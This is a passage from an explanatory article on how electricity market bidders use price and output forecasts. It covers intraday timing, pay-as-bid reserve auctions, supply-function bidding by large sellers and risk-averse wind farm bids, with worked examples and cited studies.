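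Hirsch and Ziel found the same pattern when they simulated a popular strategy with bell-shaped prices. In this strategy, the trader picks the two hours from the median forecast and takes the price limits from each hour's quantiles. The mean prices were 90 and 100, with a standard deviation of 20. As the correlation between the hours rose from 0 to 0.4 and then 0.8, the orders cleared less often and the expected profit fell. A positive correlation should help a battery owner because it makes the difference between the two prices steadier, but a trader using this strategy can't take advantage of it.

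EPEX SPOT offers a loop order, which executes a purchase and a sale together or not at all, depending on their combined cash flow, so the owner can't end up with only one of them. The owner still has to choose the hours, and with a loop order the best choice depends on the distribution of the price difference, not just its mean. Suppose the difference is always €10 for one pair of hours, while for another pair it is −€30 or +€40 with equal chance. An owner who submits plain volumes should choose the first pair and earn €10, because the mean difference in the second is only €5. With a loop order, the second pair earns €20 on average, because the order lapses when the difference is −€30.

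### Adding uncertain demand

An electricity retailer, or a site with its own solar panels, is uncertain about its net demand, which is its demand minus its wind and solar output. If it submits only volumes and pays different costs for deficits and surpluses, it needs a quantile of net demand, by the newsvendor rule, but only the mean of the price. The best volume doesn't change if demand and price tend to rise together, as long as the imbalance costs per MWh are fixed, because the retailer pays the auction price on a volume it has already chosen.

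The link between price and demand matters when a retailer bids with a curve. Suppose its customers use 80 MWh on mild evenings, when the price is €50, and 120 MWh on cold evenings, when it is €100. The retailer would like to buy more when the price is high, since a high price suggests cold weather. But a purchase curve can't rise with the price, so the best the retailer can do is buy one volume at both prices. To find out whether a price limit would help, it needs the joint distribution of price and demand.

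Beykirch and colleagues summarise the least detailed forecast that still allows the best possible bid. In plain words, their results are:

| Bidder | Net demand known, volumes only | Net demand known, bidding curve | Net demand uncertain, volumes only | Net demand uncertain, bidding curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, or plant without start-up costs | Mean price | No forecast | Mean price; distribution of demand for each hour | Joint distribution of price and demand for each hour |
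| Plant with start-up costs | Mean price | Joint distribution of prices in neighbouring hours | Mean price; joint distribution of demand in neighbouring hours | Joint distribution of price and demand across neighbouring hours |
| Storage | Mean price | Joint distribution of prices over the whole day | Mean price; joint distribution of demand over the whole day | Joint distribution of price and demand over the whole day |

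Bidders that submit only volumes don't need a price distribution. The table applies to bidders that can't move the price and know their imbalance costs per MWh in advance.

When demand is uncertain, the entries for pairs of neighbouring hours may not be enough. An operator may keep a plant running through a quiet hour to avoid paying for a second start, and that decision depends on at least three hours.

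A bidder may also gain very little from a forecast that the table calls for. *On the Value of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Beykirch, 2025) tested the theory on the energy system of a university campus. Mean forecasts were sufficient for electricity prices, while probabilistic demand forecasts significantly improved the schedules. Forecasting how demand in different hours moves together brought no improvement over forecasting each hour separately.

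### Choosing when to trade

So far the bidder has made one decision, at noon, but in the continuous intraday market it can also choose when to trade. In Germany, trading for each delivery hour opens at 15:00 the day before and closes five minutes before delivery. Buyers and sellers trade one order at a time, so the price for the same hour keeps changing. Volume on EPEX SPOT rose from 171 TWh in 2024 to 188 TWh in 2025, according to *Scenario generation of intraday electricity price paths for optimal trading* (Puć and Janczura, 2026).

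The price can take very different paths before delivery. *OrderFusion+* (Yu and Bunn, 2026) plots prices for three German delivery times on 23 July 2024. As delivery approached, the price for 18:00 fell, the price for 19:00 rose, fell and rose again, and the price for 20:00 rose and then fell. Forecasters often predict a single index, such as the average price over the last three hours of trading, which hides these movements.

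A risk-neutral seller who must choose the time of sale in advance needs only the mean price at each time, for the same reason as in the day-ahead auction. A distribution becomes useful when the seller can see the price before deciding. Suppose a seller has two chances to sell 1 MWh, and the price each time is equally likely to be €40 or €60. The seller sells at the first chance if the price is €60, and otherwise waits.

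- If the second price always equals the first, the seller earns €50 on average.
- If the two prices are independent, it earns €55.
- If the price always reverses, it earns €60.

The mean is €50 at both times in all three cases, so a forecast of the mean path gives no reason to wait or to sell. The seller needs to know how the later price depends on the earlier one, which requires forecasting whole price paths.

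Such forecasts should bring only modest gains. If the current price is always the best forecast of later prices, no rule for timing the sale earns more on average than selling at once. Puć and Janczura cite earlier work on the German market that found price changes to be largely unpredictable on average, while their volatility is easier to predict. A study that finds large gains therefore deserves a close look.

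### What path forecasts have earned

In *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning*, Chen, Lerch and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to generate possible price paths for the German market. Three hours before each delivery hour, it produced 10,000 paths covering ten periods of about 15 minutes. A simulated seller with 1 MWh per hour then sold in the period when the most paths peaked. The test covered 200 days in 2019.

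On an income scale where 0 means selling at the worst time in every hour and 100 means selling at the best, the new method scored about 52.3. Always selling in the last period, half an hour before delivery, scored 50.3, and always selling three hours before delivery scored 47.5. Using 10,000 paths therefore added two points to the score of a rule that requires no forecast. A distribution should matter least in this case, because the seller fixed the time of sale three hours ahead and never revised it.

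In *Trading on short-term path forecasts of intraday electricity prices. Part II*, Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron (2023) let the seller adjust its order during trading. They used the same 200 days and simulated a wind power producer in each of the four German grid zones. Each producer sold its forecast output in the day-ahead auction, then bought or sold the difference intraday when a better forecast arrived. From the simulated price paths they calculated a band, for example a price curve that a chosen share of the paths never exceeds. A producer with a surplus placed a limit order at the level of the band and moved it every 15 minutes. If no order cleared, it sold at the last price.

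On the same scale, the best forecasting model scored between 65.4 and 67.3 in the four zones, while rules for trading at fixed times scored between 45.4 and 53.6. In the TenneT zone, a producer with about 0.1% of the zone's wind capacity earned roughly €2,100 more over the 200 days with the model than with the best fixed-time rule.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the fixed-time rules didn't use limit orders, so the comparison mixes the value of the forecast with the value of the order type, as in the gas plant example. A rule such as "ask for €2 more than the current price until the last period" would have separated the two. Second, Marcjasz and colleagues reused the data and benchmark methods of a 2022 study by Serafin and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues report a mistake in that study's data preparation. For one method that Chen and colleagues also tested,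 Marcjasz and colleagues published an error about 40% lower in peak hours, so the mistake may have affected their figures too.

Puć and Janczura more directly tested the value of revising the plan. They generated price paths for every German quarter-hour product in 2020, in five-minute steps from about three hours to 30 minutes before delivery. Their seller had 1 MWh to sell in each quarter-hour. In one version, it chose the time of sale at the start and kept to it. In another, it gave more weight to the paths that had stayed close to the actual price so far, recalculated the best time at every step, and changed its plan if the expected improvement exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold and other parameters using 2019 data.

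The table compares versions that used the same paths, built from the model's past errors.

| Rule for choosing the time of sale | Income in 2020 | Compared with selling last |
|---|---|---|
| Always 30 minutes before delivery | €1,124,427 | |
| Peak of the median path, fixed plan | €1,138,255 | +1.2% |
| Peak of the median path, revised plan | €1,133,712 | +0.8% |
| Peak of the upper band, fixed plan | €1,115,943 | −0.8% |
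| Peak of the upper band, revised plan | €1,188,845 | +5.7% |

A median path is in effect a point forecast, and revising it didn't help. The band did worse than no forecast when the seller stuck to its first plan, but much better when the seller revised it. This fits the theory that the spread of the paths is useful only to a seller who can still change its plan.

The 5.7% gain, worth about €1.80 per MWh, comes from the version that Puć and Janczura picked as the best after seeing the year's results. A version with the same band but simpler weighting of the paths gained 5.8%. The other versions that combined model-based paths with a revised band gained 2.0% to 4.5%. The simulated seller paid no trading costs and always got the average price of the five-minute interval.

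Those assumptions matter more for a trader who has no power of its own and tries to buy low and sell high within the same three hours. The version that Puć and Janczura preferred earned €70,273 over the year, about 10% of what perfect foresight would have earned, or €2 per MWh bought and sold. Fees and the gap between the best buying and selling prices could easily use that up.

A battery owner can trade many delivery hours at once and revise all of those trades. Finding the best strategy from a full set of price paths would take too much computation, so many traders use a simpler method called rolling intrinsic. Whenever prices change, a program finds the most profitable schedule at current prices and trades towards it, ignoring the possibility that waiting would bring a better price. *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal,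 2026) added forecasts of the distribution of prices over the rest of the trading session. In simulations of 2023 and 2024, this raised profits by up to 27% for two-hour batteries and 42% for four-hour ones. The baseline used no forecast, so these figures measure the value of forecasting as a whole, not how much of the gain a mean forecast would have captured.

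## What if the bid affects the price the bidder is paid?

The gas plant owner in the previous section could offer power at its fuel cost, because the offer only decided whether the plant ran. This no longer works if the auction pays each winner the price it asked for, or if the seller is so large that its own offer moves the price. A bidder in a pay-as-bid auction needs to know how likely each offer is to win. A large seller in an ordinary auction often doesn't need probabilities.

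### Auctions that pay winners what they asked for

Grid operators pay the owners of power plants and batteries to keep capacity ready in case supply and demand don't match. Many operators buy this reserve capacity in pay-as-bid auctions. The operator sorts the offers by price, accepts the cheapest until it has enough, and pays each winner its own offer price. A higher offer earns more if it is accepted, but it is less likely to be accepted.

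Write *b* for the offer, *c* for the cost of keeping 1 MW ready for an hour, and *P*(*b*) for the chance that the operator accepts the offer. The average profit is

$$E[\text{profit}] = (b-c)\,P(b)$$

Suppose the cost is €10, and the highest accepted offer is equally likely to be anything from €40 to €80. The mean forecast is €60. An owner who offers €60 wins half the time and makes an average profit of €25. An owner who offers €45 wins seven times out of eight and makes an average profit of €30.63.

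No other offer does better than €45. Asking for €1 more earns an extra €1 whenever the offer still wins, but it also raises the chance of losing the whole margin *b* − *c*. The two effects balance when

$$b-c = \frac{P(b)}{f(b)}$$

where *f*(*b*) is the probability density of the highest accepted offer. In this example the right-hand side is 80 − *b*, so the best offer is halfway between the cost and €80. Swider, in *Simultaneous Bidding on Day-Ahead Auction Markets*, traces this way of bidding to a model that Lawrence Friedman published in 1956.

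An owner with a cost of €50 should offer €65 in the same auction. The best offer is therefore the 12.5% quantile for one owner and the 62.5% quantile for the other, so a single point forecast can't be the best offer for both.

The gain also depends on the uncertainty, but differently than it did for wind farms. In the table, the cost is always €10 and the mean forecast €60.

| Range of the highest accepted offer | Best offer | Profit from the best offer | Profit from offering €60 | Profit from always offering €45 |
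|---|---|---|---|---|
| €55 to €65 | €55 | €45.00 | €25.00 | €35.00 |
| €40 to €80 | €45 | €30.63 | €25.00 | €30.63 |
| €20 to €100 | €55 | €25.31 | €25.00 | €24.06 |

An owner who offers the mean forecast loses half the auctions however accurate the forecast is, so it gains most from using the distribution when the uncertainty is small. Any experienced trader would notice these losses and ask for less than the forecast. But the right discount is €5 in the first and third rows and €15 in the second, so a fixed discount will often be wrong. The gain from using the distribution is usually much smaller when compared with a fixed discount than with the mean forecast.

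### Where pay-as-bid survives

The answer depends on the type of reserve. Operators usually buy capacity (the promise to be ready) separately from energy (what the plant delivers when called). In Germany, plants and batteries must fully deliver frequency containment reserve (FCR) within 30 seconds, automatic frequency restoration reserve (aFRR) within five minutes and manual reserve (mFRR) within 15 minutes, according to *The balancing energy market has started* by the country's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

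Austria, Czechia and Germany have bought aFRR capacity together since September 2025, and ENTSO-E's *ALPACA* lists the pricing rule as pay-as-bid. Austria's grid operator applies the same rule to mFRR capacity, according to APG's *Tertiary Control*. Belgium's grid operator, Elia, uses it for both types, according to its *Remuneration and settlement*, although it had considered changing the rule. Elia's *Remuneration of mFRR & aFRR capacity* (2020) concluded that the theory favoured a uniform price, provided that the market had enough competing suppliers.

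Other reserve auctions pay every winner the same price. The trade publication REGlobal reports that the joint European FCR auction does so, and ENTSO-E's *The Nordic aFRR capacity markets* describes the same rule for Nordic capacity. For reserve energy, ENTSO-E (2025) notes that most operators introduce uniform pricing when they join the European platforms. A battery owner in Germany may therefore need the distribution of the highest accepted offer when bidding for aFRR capacity, but not when bidding for FCR on the same day.

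If the auction in the example paid a uniform price and rivals' offers stayed the same, the owner could offer its €10 cost, receive €60 on average and earn €50 with no forecast. But those offers are high partly because pay-as-bid pricing gives every bidder a reason to ask for more than its cost. Flinkerbusch (2011), in *A more efficient procurement mechanism for reserve capacity*, found that German reserve bidders asked for far more than their costs. Anderson and Holmberg (2023) modelled auctions with many small bidders who have different information, and concluded that uniform pricing is often the better format.

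### Estimating the chance of winning, and the cost

The simplest estimate of *P*(*b*) comes from past auctions. *Optimizing the Marketing of Flexibility for a Virtual Battery* (2023) takes the highest accepted price for each product on each of 30 days and counts how often it fell below each of a set of price levels. This gives a usable distribution without a forecasting model. But it doesn't account for a cold spell or plant outage tomorrow, and 30 observations are too few to estimate the probability of rare prices well.

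Another approach starts from a point forecast. In *Data-Driven Sequential Market Optimization for Front-of-the-Meter Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026), the operator splits its aFRR capacity into 1 MW offers at several prices, because a single price could leave all of it unsold. But for a small risk-neutral bidder, the same price is best for every megawatt. In the example, offers of €40, €50 and €60 earn €28.33 per MW on average, €2.30 less than offering every megawatt at €45. Using several prices mainly protects the owner against a bad price guess.

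Calculating the cost of providing reserve can also require a price distribution. The joint aFRR auction closes at 09:00, three hours before the day-ahead auction, so an owner who promises capacity gives up a day-ahead sale before knowing the price. The previous section's gas plant burns €50 of fuel per MWh and faces a price of €30 or €70 with equal chance. If it can start fast enough to provide reserve without running, its cost of promising capacity is the €10 it would have earned on average with a limit order in the day-ahead auction. This is the €10 cost in the example. An owner with only the mean price of €50 would conclude that the plant gives up nothing.

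For hydropower, the main cost of selling is the value of the water the owner could have kept. Suppose a reservoir has room for 60 GWh, the week's inflow is equally likely to be 20 or 80 GWh, and water that stays in the reservoir will earn €60/MWh later. An owner who plans for the mean inflow of 50 GWh expects no spill and refuses any price below €60 today. But half the time the reservoir overflows and the extra water is lost, so keeping it is worth only €30/MWh on average, and the owner should accept €50. *Modelling power markets with multi-stage stochastic Nash equilibria* (2019) describes a method that handles this for a whole system. The method calculates the future revenue from stored water, then chooses how much to offer at each price in each inflow scenario, given a distribution of market prices.

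### A worked case from German reserve auctions

Swider applied the acceptance rule to German tertiary reserve (now mFRR) in 2005, for a company with two coal plants, two gas plants and a pumped-storage plant. He estimated the distributions of the cheapest and the most expensive accepted offers from published auction results, and calculated the best way to divide the company's capacity between the day-ahead auction and the reserve auctions of two grid operators, RWE and E.ON.

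Swider's model also accounts for the size of the offer. If an operator needs 750 MW, a tiny offer wins when it is cheaper than the most expensive offer the operator would otherwise take. An offer of 375 MW has to displace half of the accepted capacity, so Swider assumed it must be cheaper than the price halfway up the list of accepted offers. At the same price, a larger offer is therefore less likely to win, which gives the company a reason to split its capacity between markets.

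The table shows the offers he calculated, in euros per MW.

| Auction and hours | Expected cheapest accepted offer | Expected most expensive accepted offer | Best offer | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWE, 00:00–04:00 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 81 MW |
| RWE, 04:00–08:00 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 14.2 | 81 MW |
| RWE, 16:00–20:00 | 28.2 | 29.0 | 28.2 | 81 MW |
| RWE, 20:00–24:00 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 9.9 | 81 MW |
| E.ON, 06:00–22:00 | 126.5 | 128.1 | 122.9 | 144 MW |
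| E.ON, other hours | 15.6 | 16.8 | 15.5 | 192 MW |

The best offers are all near or below the cheapest accepted offer. This resembles the top row of the earlier table, where the margin is large compared with the uncertainty and the bidder should make fairly sure of winning. The company's expected profit for the day was €23,726, of which €18,778 came from reserve. Swider calculated that profit from the same distributions he used to choose the offers, so it doesn't measure how much more the company would have earned than a bidder with point forecasts and a sensible discount. Swider and Christoph Weber later developed the approach in *Bidding under price uncertainty in multi-unit pay-as-bid procurement auctions* (2007).

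### A seller large enough to move the price

A price-taker who offers at cost has one difficulty left, which is fitting a limited number of price steps to its cost curve. Neame, Philpott and Pritchard (2003) study this problem in *Offer Stack Optimisation in Electricity Pool Markets*. A company that owns a large share of the plants has a different problem, because selling more lowers the price it is paid for everything it sells.

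Suppose its cost is €20/MWh. Its rivals offer 10 MWh more for every €1 that the price rises, so the demand left for the company at price *p* is

$$q = \varepsilon - 10\,p$$

Economists call this the residual demand curve. The company doesn't know ε at noon, because it depends on the weather and on what other firms do. If ε is 1,000 and the company sells 400 MWh, the price is €60/MWh.

For a given ε, raising the price by €1 earns the bidder €1 more on each of the *q* MWh it sells, but loses 10 MWh of sales with a margin of *p* − 20 each. The gain and loss balance when *q* = 10(*p* − 20), so the bidder should offer this curve. The table compares it with a fixed volume and a fixed price, both chosen for the mean value of ε.

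| ε | Best price | Best volume | Profit with the curve | Profit selling 400 MWh at any price | Profit asking €60 for any volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | €40 | 200 MWh | €4,000 | €0 | €0 |
| 1,000 | €60 | 400 MWh | €16,000 | €16,000 | €16,000 |
| 1,400 | €80 | 600 MWh | €36,000 | €32,000 | €32,000 |
| Average, if equally likely | | | €18,667 | €16,000 | €16,000 |

The curve passes through the best point in every row, so it is the best offer whatever the probabilities of the three rows. Even a company that knew ε in advance would earn no more. The gain of €2,667 over a fixed volume comes from the form of the bid, as it did for the gas plant with a limit order. Economists call such a curve a supply function. Klemperer and Meyer (1989), in *Supply Function Equilibria in Oligopoly under Uncertainty*, argued that a firm facing uncertain demand adapts better with a supply function than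 by fixing either its price or its quantity.

### The market distribution function

A curve can't always pass through every best point, so a seller needs a way to compare curves that miss some. Edward Anderson and Andrew Philpott provided one in *Optimal Offer Construction in Electricity Markets* (2002). Their market distribution function ψ(*q*, *p*) is the probability that the market won't buy all of a quantity *q* that the seller offers at a price *p*.

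If ε in the example is equally likely to be anything from 600 to 1,400, an offer of 400 MWh at €60 has a 50% chance of not selling in full, because that happens when ε is below 1,000. Raising either the price to €70 or the quantity to 500 MWh increases that chance to 62.5%.

Now follow an offer curve upwards from its lowest price. Between two neighbouring points ψ rises a little, and that rise is the probability that the market clears between them. Multiplying each rise by the profit *R*(*q*, *p*) at that point, and adding up along the curve *s*, gives the average profit:

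$$v(s) = \int_s R(q,p)\,d\psi(q,p)$$

Anderson and Xu (2005), in *Optimal Supply Functions in Electricity Markets with Option Contracts and Non-Smooth Costs*, explain how to find the best curve from this. Shifting the curve slightly near a point doesn't change the average profit if

$$g\,\bigl[(p-C'(q))\,(-D'(p)) - q\bigr] = 0$$

Here *C*′(*q*) is the cost of one more MWh, *D*′(*p*) is the slope of the residual demand curve (−10 in the example), and *g* is the probability density of the demand level at which the market would clear at that point. Because *g* multiplies the whole bracket, dividing by it wherever it isn't zero leaves the rule from the example.

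Contracts change the company's best curve, but the curve may still not depend on the probabilities. Suppose the company has already sold 200 MWh at a fixed price through a contract that settles the difference from the market price. Its best curve becomes *q* = 200 + 10(*p* − 20), because it no longer gains from a higher market price on those 200 MWh. When ε is 1,000, the price falls from €60 to €50.

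The company still has to forecast how strongly its rivals respond to the price. The combined buying and selling curves that Nord Pool has published for its auction since 2012 help with this. Steinbakk, Lenkoski and colleagues (2018), in *Using published bid/ask curves to error dress spot electricity price forecasts*, instead used them to forecast a distribution of prices. They repeatedly shifted the traded volume on the previous day's curve by a random forecast error and read off the price. The same volume error moves the price much more where the curve is steep than where it is flat. Their distributions were more accurate than two that they built from past price errors alone, but they did not test any bids.

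### When the probabilities matter again

The exchange requires that the quantity a company offers never fall as the price rises, but the most profitable points under different conditions can break this rule. Suppose that on mild evenings few rival plants are running, and the company's residual demand is *q* = 500 − 5*p*. On cold evenings demand is higher but more rivals respond, and it is *q* = 1,200 − 20*p*. If the company's cost is €20 per MWh, its most profitable point is 200 MWh at €60 on a mild evening and 400 MWh at €40 on a cold one. A curve through both points would offer less at the higher price, so the exchange wouldn't allow it.

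The company has to compromise, and the best compromise depends on how likely the evening is to be cold or mild. If the evening has an 80% chance of being cold, the company should offer to sell any volume at about €41. If it has an 80% chance of being mild, the company should offer to sell about 212 MWh at any price. Making the first offer when the evening is likely to be mild would reduce its profit by about €1,050 on average, or 14%. The company could not tell from the mean of the two demand curves which type of offer to make.

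Some contracts cause the same problem. If the company holds an option to sell 200 MWh at €50, the option protects it only when the price is below €50. Its ideal curve then offers 500 MWh just below €50 and 300 MWh just above it, which the exchange doesn't allow. A limit on the number of price steps has a similar effect, because the company should place its few steps where the market is likely to clear.

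Capacity limits can also make equilibrium bids depend on the distribution of demand. *Supply Function Equilibria Always Exist* (Anderson, 2011) gives an example of two competing firms with different costs, one of which reaches its capacity when demand is high. In this example, no two supply curves are best responses to each other at every level of demand. An equilibrium still exists, but in it one firm offers the same volume over a range of prices, and where that stretch of its curve lies depends on the distribution of demand.

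Under pay-as-bid, the probabilities of different demand levels still affect the best bid, because a seller's bid fixes the price it receives for each MWh before demand is known. *Comparing Supply Function Equilibria of Pay-as-Bid and Uniform-Price Auctions* (Holmberg, 2005) found that whether an equilibrium exists can depend on the shape of the demand distribution.

### Rivals who react

Most of this theory treats rivals' offers as uncertain but unaffected by the firm's own bids. Anderson and Xu call this single-firm view a significant limitation, because the same companies compete in the auction every day and learn from each other. They defend it by arguing that a generator rarely knows its rivals' costs and can hardly work out their contracts, which change from day to day.

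There is evidence that large companies bid roughly as the theory suggests. Hortacsu and Puller modelled firms in the Texas balancing auction as choosing whole curves under uncertain demand, and Anderson reports that research on that market found supply function models approximate the large firms' behaviour reasonably well. This evidence doesn't show how much the firms would lose by using a simpler forecast.

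Backtests on past prices are least reliable for bidders whose bids affect the price. Suppose the company sold 400 MWh at €60 last year, and a researcher tests a strategy that would have sold 500 MWh. At the recorded price, the strategy makes a profit of €20,000 instead of €16,000. But the extra 100 MWh would have cut the price to €50 and the profit to €15,000. The organisers of the 2024 British competition avoided part of this problem by moving the imbalance price against each team, but they could not simulate other firms changing their bids.

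Swider tried to include one such reaction. If a large company wins a pay-as-bid auction with an unusually low offer, rivals see it in the published results and offer lower prices next time. He estimated that this effect was roughly three to five times as strong in the RWE auctions as in the E.ON auctions. That is why his best offers were above the expected cheapest offer in most RWE auctions and below it in the E.ON auctions.

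Reactions can also push prices up. Heim and Gotz (2021), in *Do Pay-As-Bid Auctions Favor Collusion?*, examined a steep rise in German reserve prices that higher costs did not seem to explain. They found a concentrated market in which the operator could not do without certain suppliers. A small bidder who relied on a distribution estimated from the months before the rise would have asked for far too little.

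A bidder who doesn't trust its probabilities can base its bid on just the range of possible outcomes. In *Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions under Limited Information*, Kasberger and Woodward (2025) calculate bids that minimize the largest possible loss from misjudging rivals. In the first example, the owner's cost was €10 and the highest accepted offer was somewhere between €40 and €80. If the owner has no idea which values are likelier, this method gives an offer of €45. If that offer just misses, the owner gives up almost €35. If it wins when €80 would also have won, the owner gives up €35. Any other offer risks a larger loss. The answer matches the earlier one only because the earlier example made every value in the range equally likely.

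## How does a wish to avoid losses change the answer?

Nearly every bidder so far has cared only about average profit, so under a single price the wind farm could choose between selling everything and selling nothing from the average price spread alone. A bidder who also wants to avoid large losses needs to know how large a loss might be and how likely it is, which the average doesn't show.

Suppose the 100 MWh farm expects a day-ahead price of €50 and an average imbalance price of €45. That average could come from a 30% chance of €80 and a 70% chance of €30, or from a 10% chance of €180 and a 90% chance of €30. Either way, each MWh sold adds €5 on average, so a risk-neutral operator sells 100 MWh. If the system then runs short and the farm produces only 10 MWh, it loses €2,200 in the first case and €11,200 in the second.

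### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk (VaR) at level *α* is the *α*-quantile of income. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average income in the worst share *α* of cases:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(R)\,du$$

Many traders quote both measures as losses, with the opposite sign. Here both are incomes, so higher is better.

This example uses the ten equally likely output scenarios from the first section, which have a mean of 40 MWh. The system is short in the scenarios with 10, 30 and 50 MWh, and the imbalance price is €80. In the other seven, the system has a surplus and the price is €30. If the farm sells 100 MWh, its ten possible incomes, from worst to best, are −€2,200, −€600, €1,000, €2,450, €2,600, €2,750, €2,900, €3,800, €4,250 and €4,550. The average is €2,150. The 20% VaR is the second-worst income, −€600, and the 20% CVaR is the average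 of the two worst, −€1,400.

| Volume sold | Average income | 20% VaR | 20% CVaR | Worst income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MWh | €1,650 | €600 | €525 | €450 |
| 4 MWh | €1,670 | €680 | €605 | €530 |
| 39 MWh | €1,845 | €1,230 | €430 | −€370 |
| 100 MWh | €2,150 | −€600 | −€1,400 | −€2,200 |

The bid of 39 MWh has the highest VaR of any possible bid, €1,230, even though it can lose €370. If that loss were €37,000, CVaR would fall sharply but VaR would be the same, because VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes below the quantile are.

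A common objective for a risk-averse bidder, which Botterud, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Use of Wind Power Forecasting in Operational Decisions*, apply to wind farms, is to maximise

$$E[R] + w\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R)$$

The weight *w* measures how much average income the bidder would give up to do better in the bad cases. When *w* is zero, the farm sells 100 MWh.

Above 39 MWh, the two worst outcomes are both shortages in which the farm has to buy power back. Each extra MWh sold costs €30 in both, so it lowers the CVaR by €30 and raises average income by only €5. Between 4 and 39 MWh, one of the two worst outcomes is a shortage and the other is a surplus with little wind. An extra MWh costs €30 in the first and earns €20 in the second, so it lowers the CVaR by only €5. The farm therefore sells 100 MWh if *w* is below 1/6. A moderately cautious farm, with *w* between 1/6 and 1, sells 39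 MWh, which is almost exactly its expected output.

A very cautious operator, with a weight above 1, sells only 4 MWh. Power that the farm hasn't sold in advance earns a low price at worst, while power that it has sold and can't deliver may cost more than the farm earns. The operator needs the joint scenarios of output and price to find any of these bids except the 100 MWh one.

Under two-price settlement, caution changes the bid less. If the farm's output is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 MWh, and it always loses €15 per missing MWh and €5 per surplus MWh, putting a weight of 0.1 on the 10% CVaR lowers its best bid from 25 to 17.5 MWh. If the penalties vary, a risk-averse operator cannot rely only on their averages, as a risk-neutral one can, because a rare penalty of €150 per MWh hurts it more than a steady one of €15.

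Franck Bourry and colleagues studied this version of the problem in *Advanced strategies for wind power trading in short-term electricity markets*. According to Botterud and colleagues, Bourry's team turned a probabilistic wind forecast into a distribution of the imbalance cost, chose the bid using CVaR, and tested the method on a year of data under Danish rules. In a follow-up, *Risk-Based Strategies for Wind/Pumped-Hydro Coordination under Electricity Markets*, Bourry, Costa and Kariniotakis used a pumped-hydro plant to reduce the same risk.

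### Limiting the bet in Britain and Belgium

A simpler approach is to choose the direction of the bet from the expected spread and limit the bet's size. Browell (2017), in *Risk Constrained Trading Strategies for Stochastic Generation with a Single-Price Balancing Market*, simulated this for five British wind farms from November 2015 to May 2016, the first six months of single pricing in Britain. For each half-hour, he forecast the chance that the system would be short and the imbalance price in either case. The simulated farms sold more than their forecast output when the expected imbalance price was below the day-ahead price, and less when it was above.

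He tried three kinds of limit: a percentage of the forecast output, a fixed share of capacity, and a pair of quantiles, such as the 95% quantile for selling more and the 5% quantile for selling less. The table shows some of his results. The loss column gives the loss that the farms exceeded in 1% of half-hours. Only the comparison between rows matters.

| Bid | Income per MWh | Loss exceeded 1% of the time | Average imbalance, share of capacity |
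|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast output | £34.82 | £0.54 | 9% |
| 75% or 25% quantile | £35.48 | £0.10 | 11% |
| 95% or 5% quantile | £36.62 | £0.11 | 20% |
| Forecast plus or minus 50% | £36.65 | −£0.02 | 21% |
| Twice the forecast, or nothing | £38.40 | £0.00 | 38% |
| Forecast plus or minus half of capacity | £37.89 | £2.16 | 35% |
| Full capacity, or nothing | £39.00 | £4.52 | 46% |

Selling either twice the forecast or nothing earned 10% more than selling the forecast, with smaller losses. Selling either full capacity or nothing added only another 1.6% and brought by far the largest losses. On a calm day, a farm that sells its full capacity has to buy nearly all of it back, while one that sells twice its forecast takes only a small risk. Selling the forecast also carries risk, because farms will sometimes produce too little just when the system is short. Choosing correctly, more often than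 not, whether to sell more or less than the forecast avoids some of those losses.

The percentage limit, which needs only a point forecast of output, earned almost the same income as the quantile limit (£36.65 against £36.62) with smaller losses. The distribution of output therefore added nothing here, and the gain came from forecasting the spread. That forecast had to include the size of the price moves as well as their direction. Farms that bet everything on the more likely direction earned only £34.34, less than they would have by bidding their forecast output, because a shortage moved the price by £22.98 on average and a surplus by only £9.33.

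A real trader would probably have gained less. Browell trained his forecasting models on all the other days in the period, including later ones. He adds in the journal version (2018) that a user would have to choose the limit in advance. He also notes that Britain's imbalance averages only about 300 MWh per half-hour, so a large farm's own imbalance would move the price against it. In the 2024 trading competition, where the organisers charged for price impact, a 0.6% gain from strategic bidding was enough to stand out.

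Price impact changes the result completely for a large farm. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2025), in *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme*, studied an offshore farm in Belgium. They limited the average squared imbalance to a chosen value *A*, and derived the best bid:

$$x^* = E[Y] \pm \sqrt{A - \text{Var}(Y)}$$

The sign is plus if the expected day-ahead price is above the expected imbalance price and minus if it is below, and the bid must stay between zero and capacity. Suppose the 100 MWh farm accepts a typical imbalance of 35 MWh, so that *A* is 35². If its output could be anything from 0 to 100 MWh, it sells 30 or 70 MWh. If its output will be between 40 and 60 MWh, it sells about 15 or 85 MWh. The forecast's variance now determines how far the bid is from the expected output, and a more certain forecast allows a larger difference.

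Bruninx and colleagues used data from the first half of 2024 to test bids ranging from the point forecast to all or nothing. At historical imbalance prices, bids further from the point forecast always earned more. But when they recalculated each price from the reserve offers that the grid operator would have needed, the all-or-nothing bids lost money over the half-year. The Belgian system's imbalance was under 100 MW in either direction about 58% of the time, so a single large farm could reverse it. Bids limited to a quarter of the way from the point forecast to all or nothing still earned more than the point forecast. However, the simulated farm knew the actual prices when it bid, so these profits are an upper bound.

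The recorded prices also made the bets look safer than they were. A trader who calculates VaR or CVaR from historical prices leaves out the losses that its own bid would cause.

### Caution in a US-style market

Most American markets settle deviations from the day-ahead schedule at one real-time price, sometimes with an added charge. Botterud and colleagues simulated a hypothetical wind farm in Illinois. In one early-morning hour, the farm expected to produce 17% of its capacity, and the expected price was $25.49/MWh day-ahead and $23.96 in real time. A risk-neutral operator sold 100% of capacity day-ahead. An operator that put a weight of 0.1 on the 5% CVaR, the average result in the worst 5% of cases, sold 2%. The cautious bid lowered expected profit by $1.73 per MW and reduced the average loss in those worst cases from $36 to 14 cents.

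They also ran the strategies for a whole October. The table shows the month's profit per MW and the average hourly result in the worst 5% of hours, with and without a $5 charge per MWh of deviation.

| Bid | Profit, no charge | Worst 5% of hours | Profit, $5 charge | Worst 5% of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | $7,145 | −$2.17 | $6,518 | −$3.64 |
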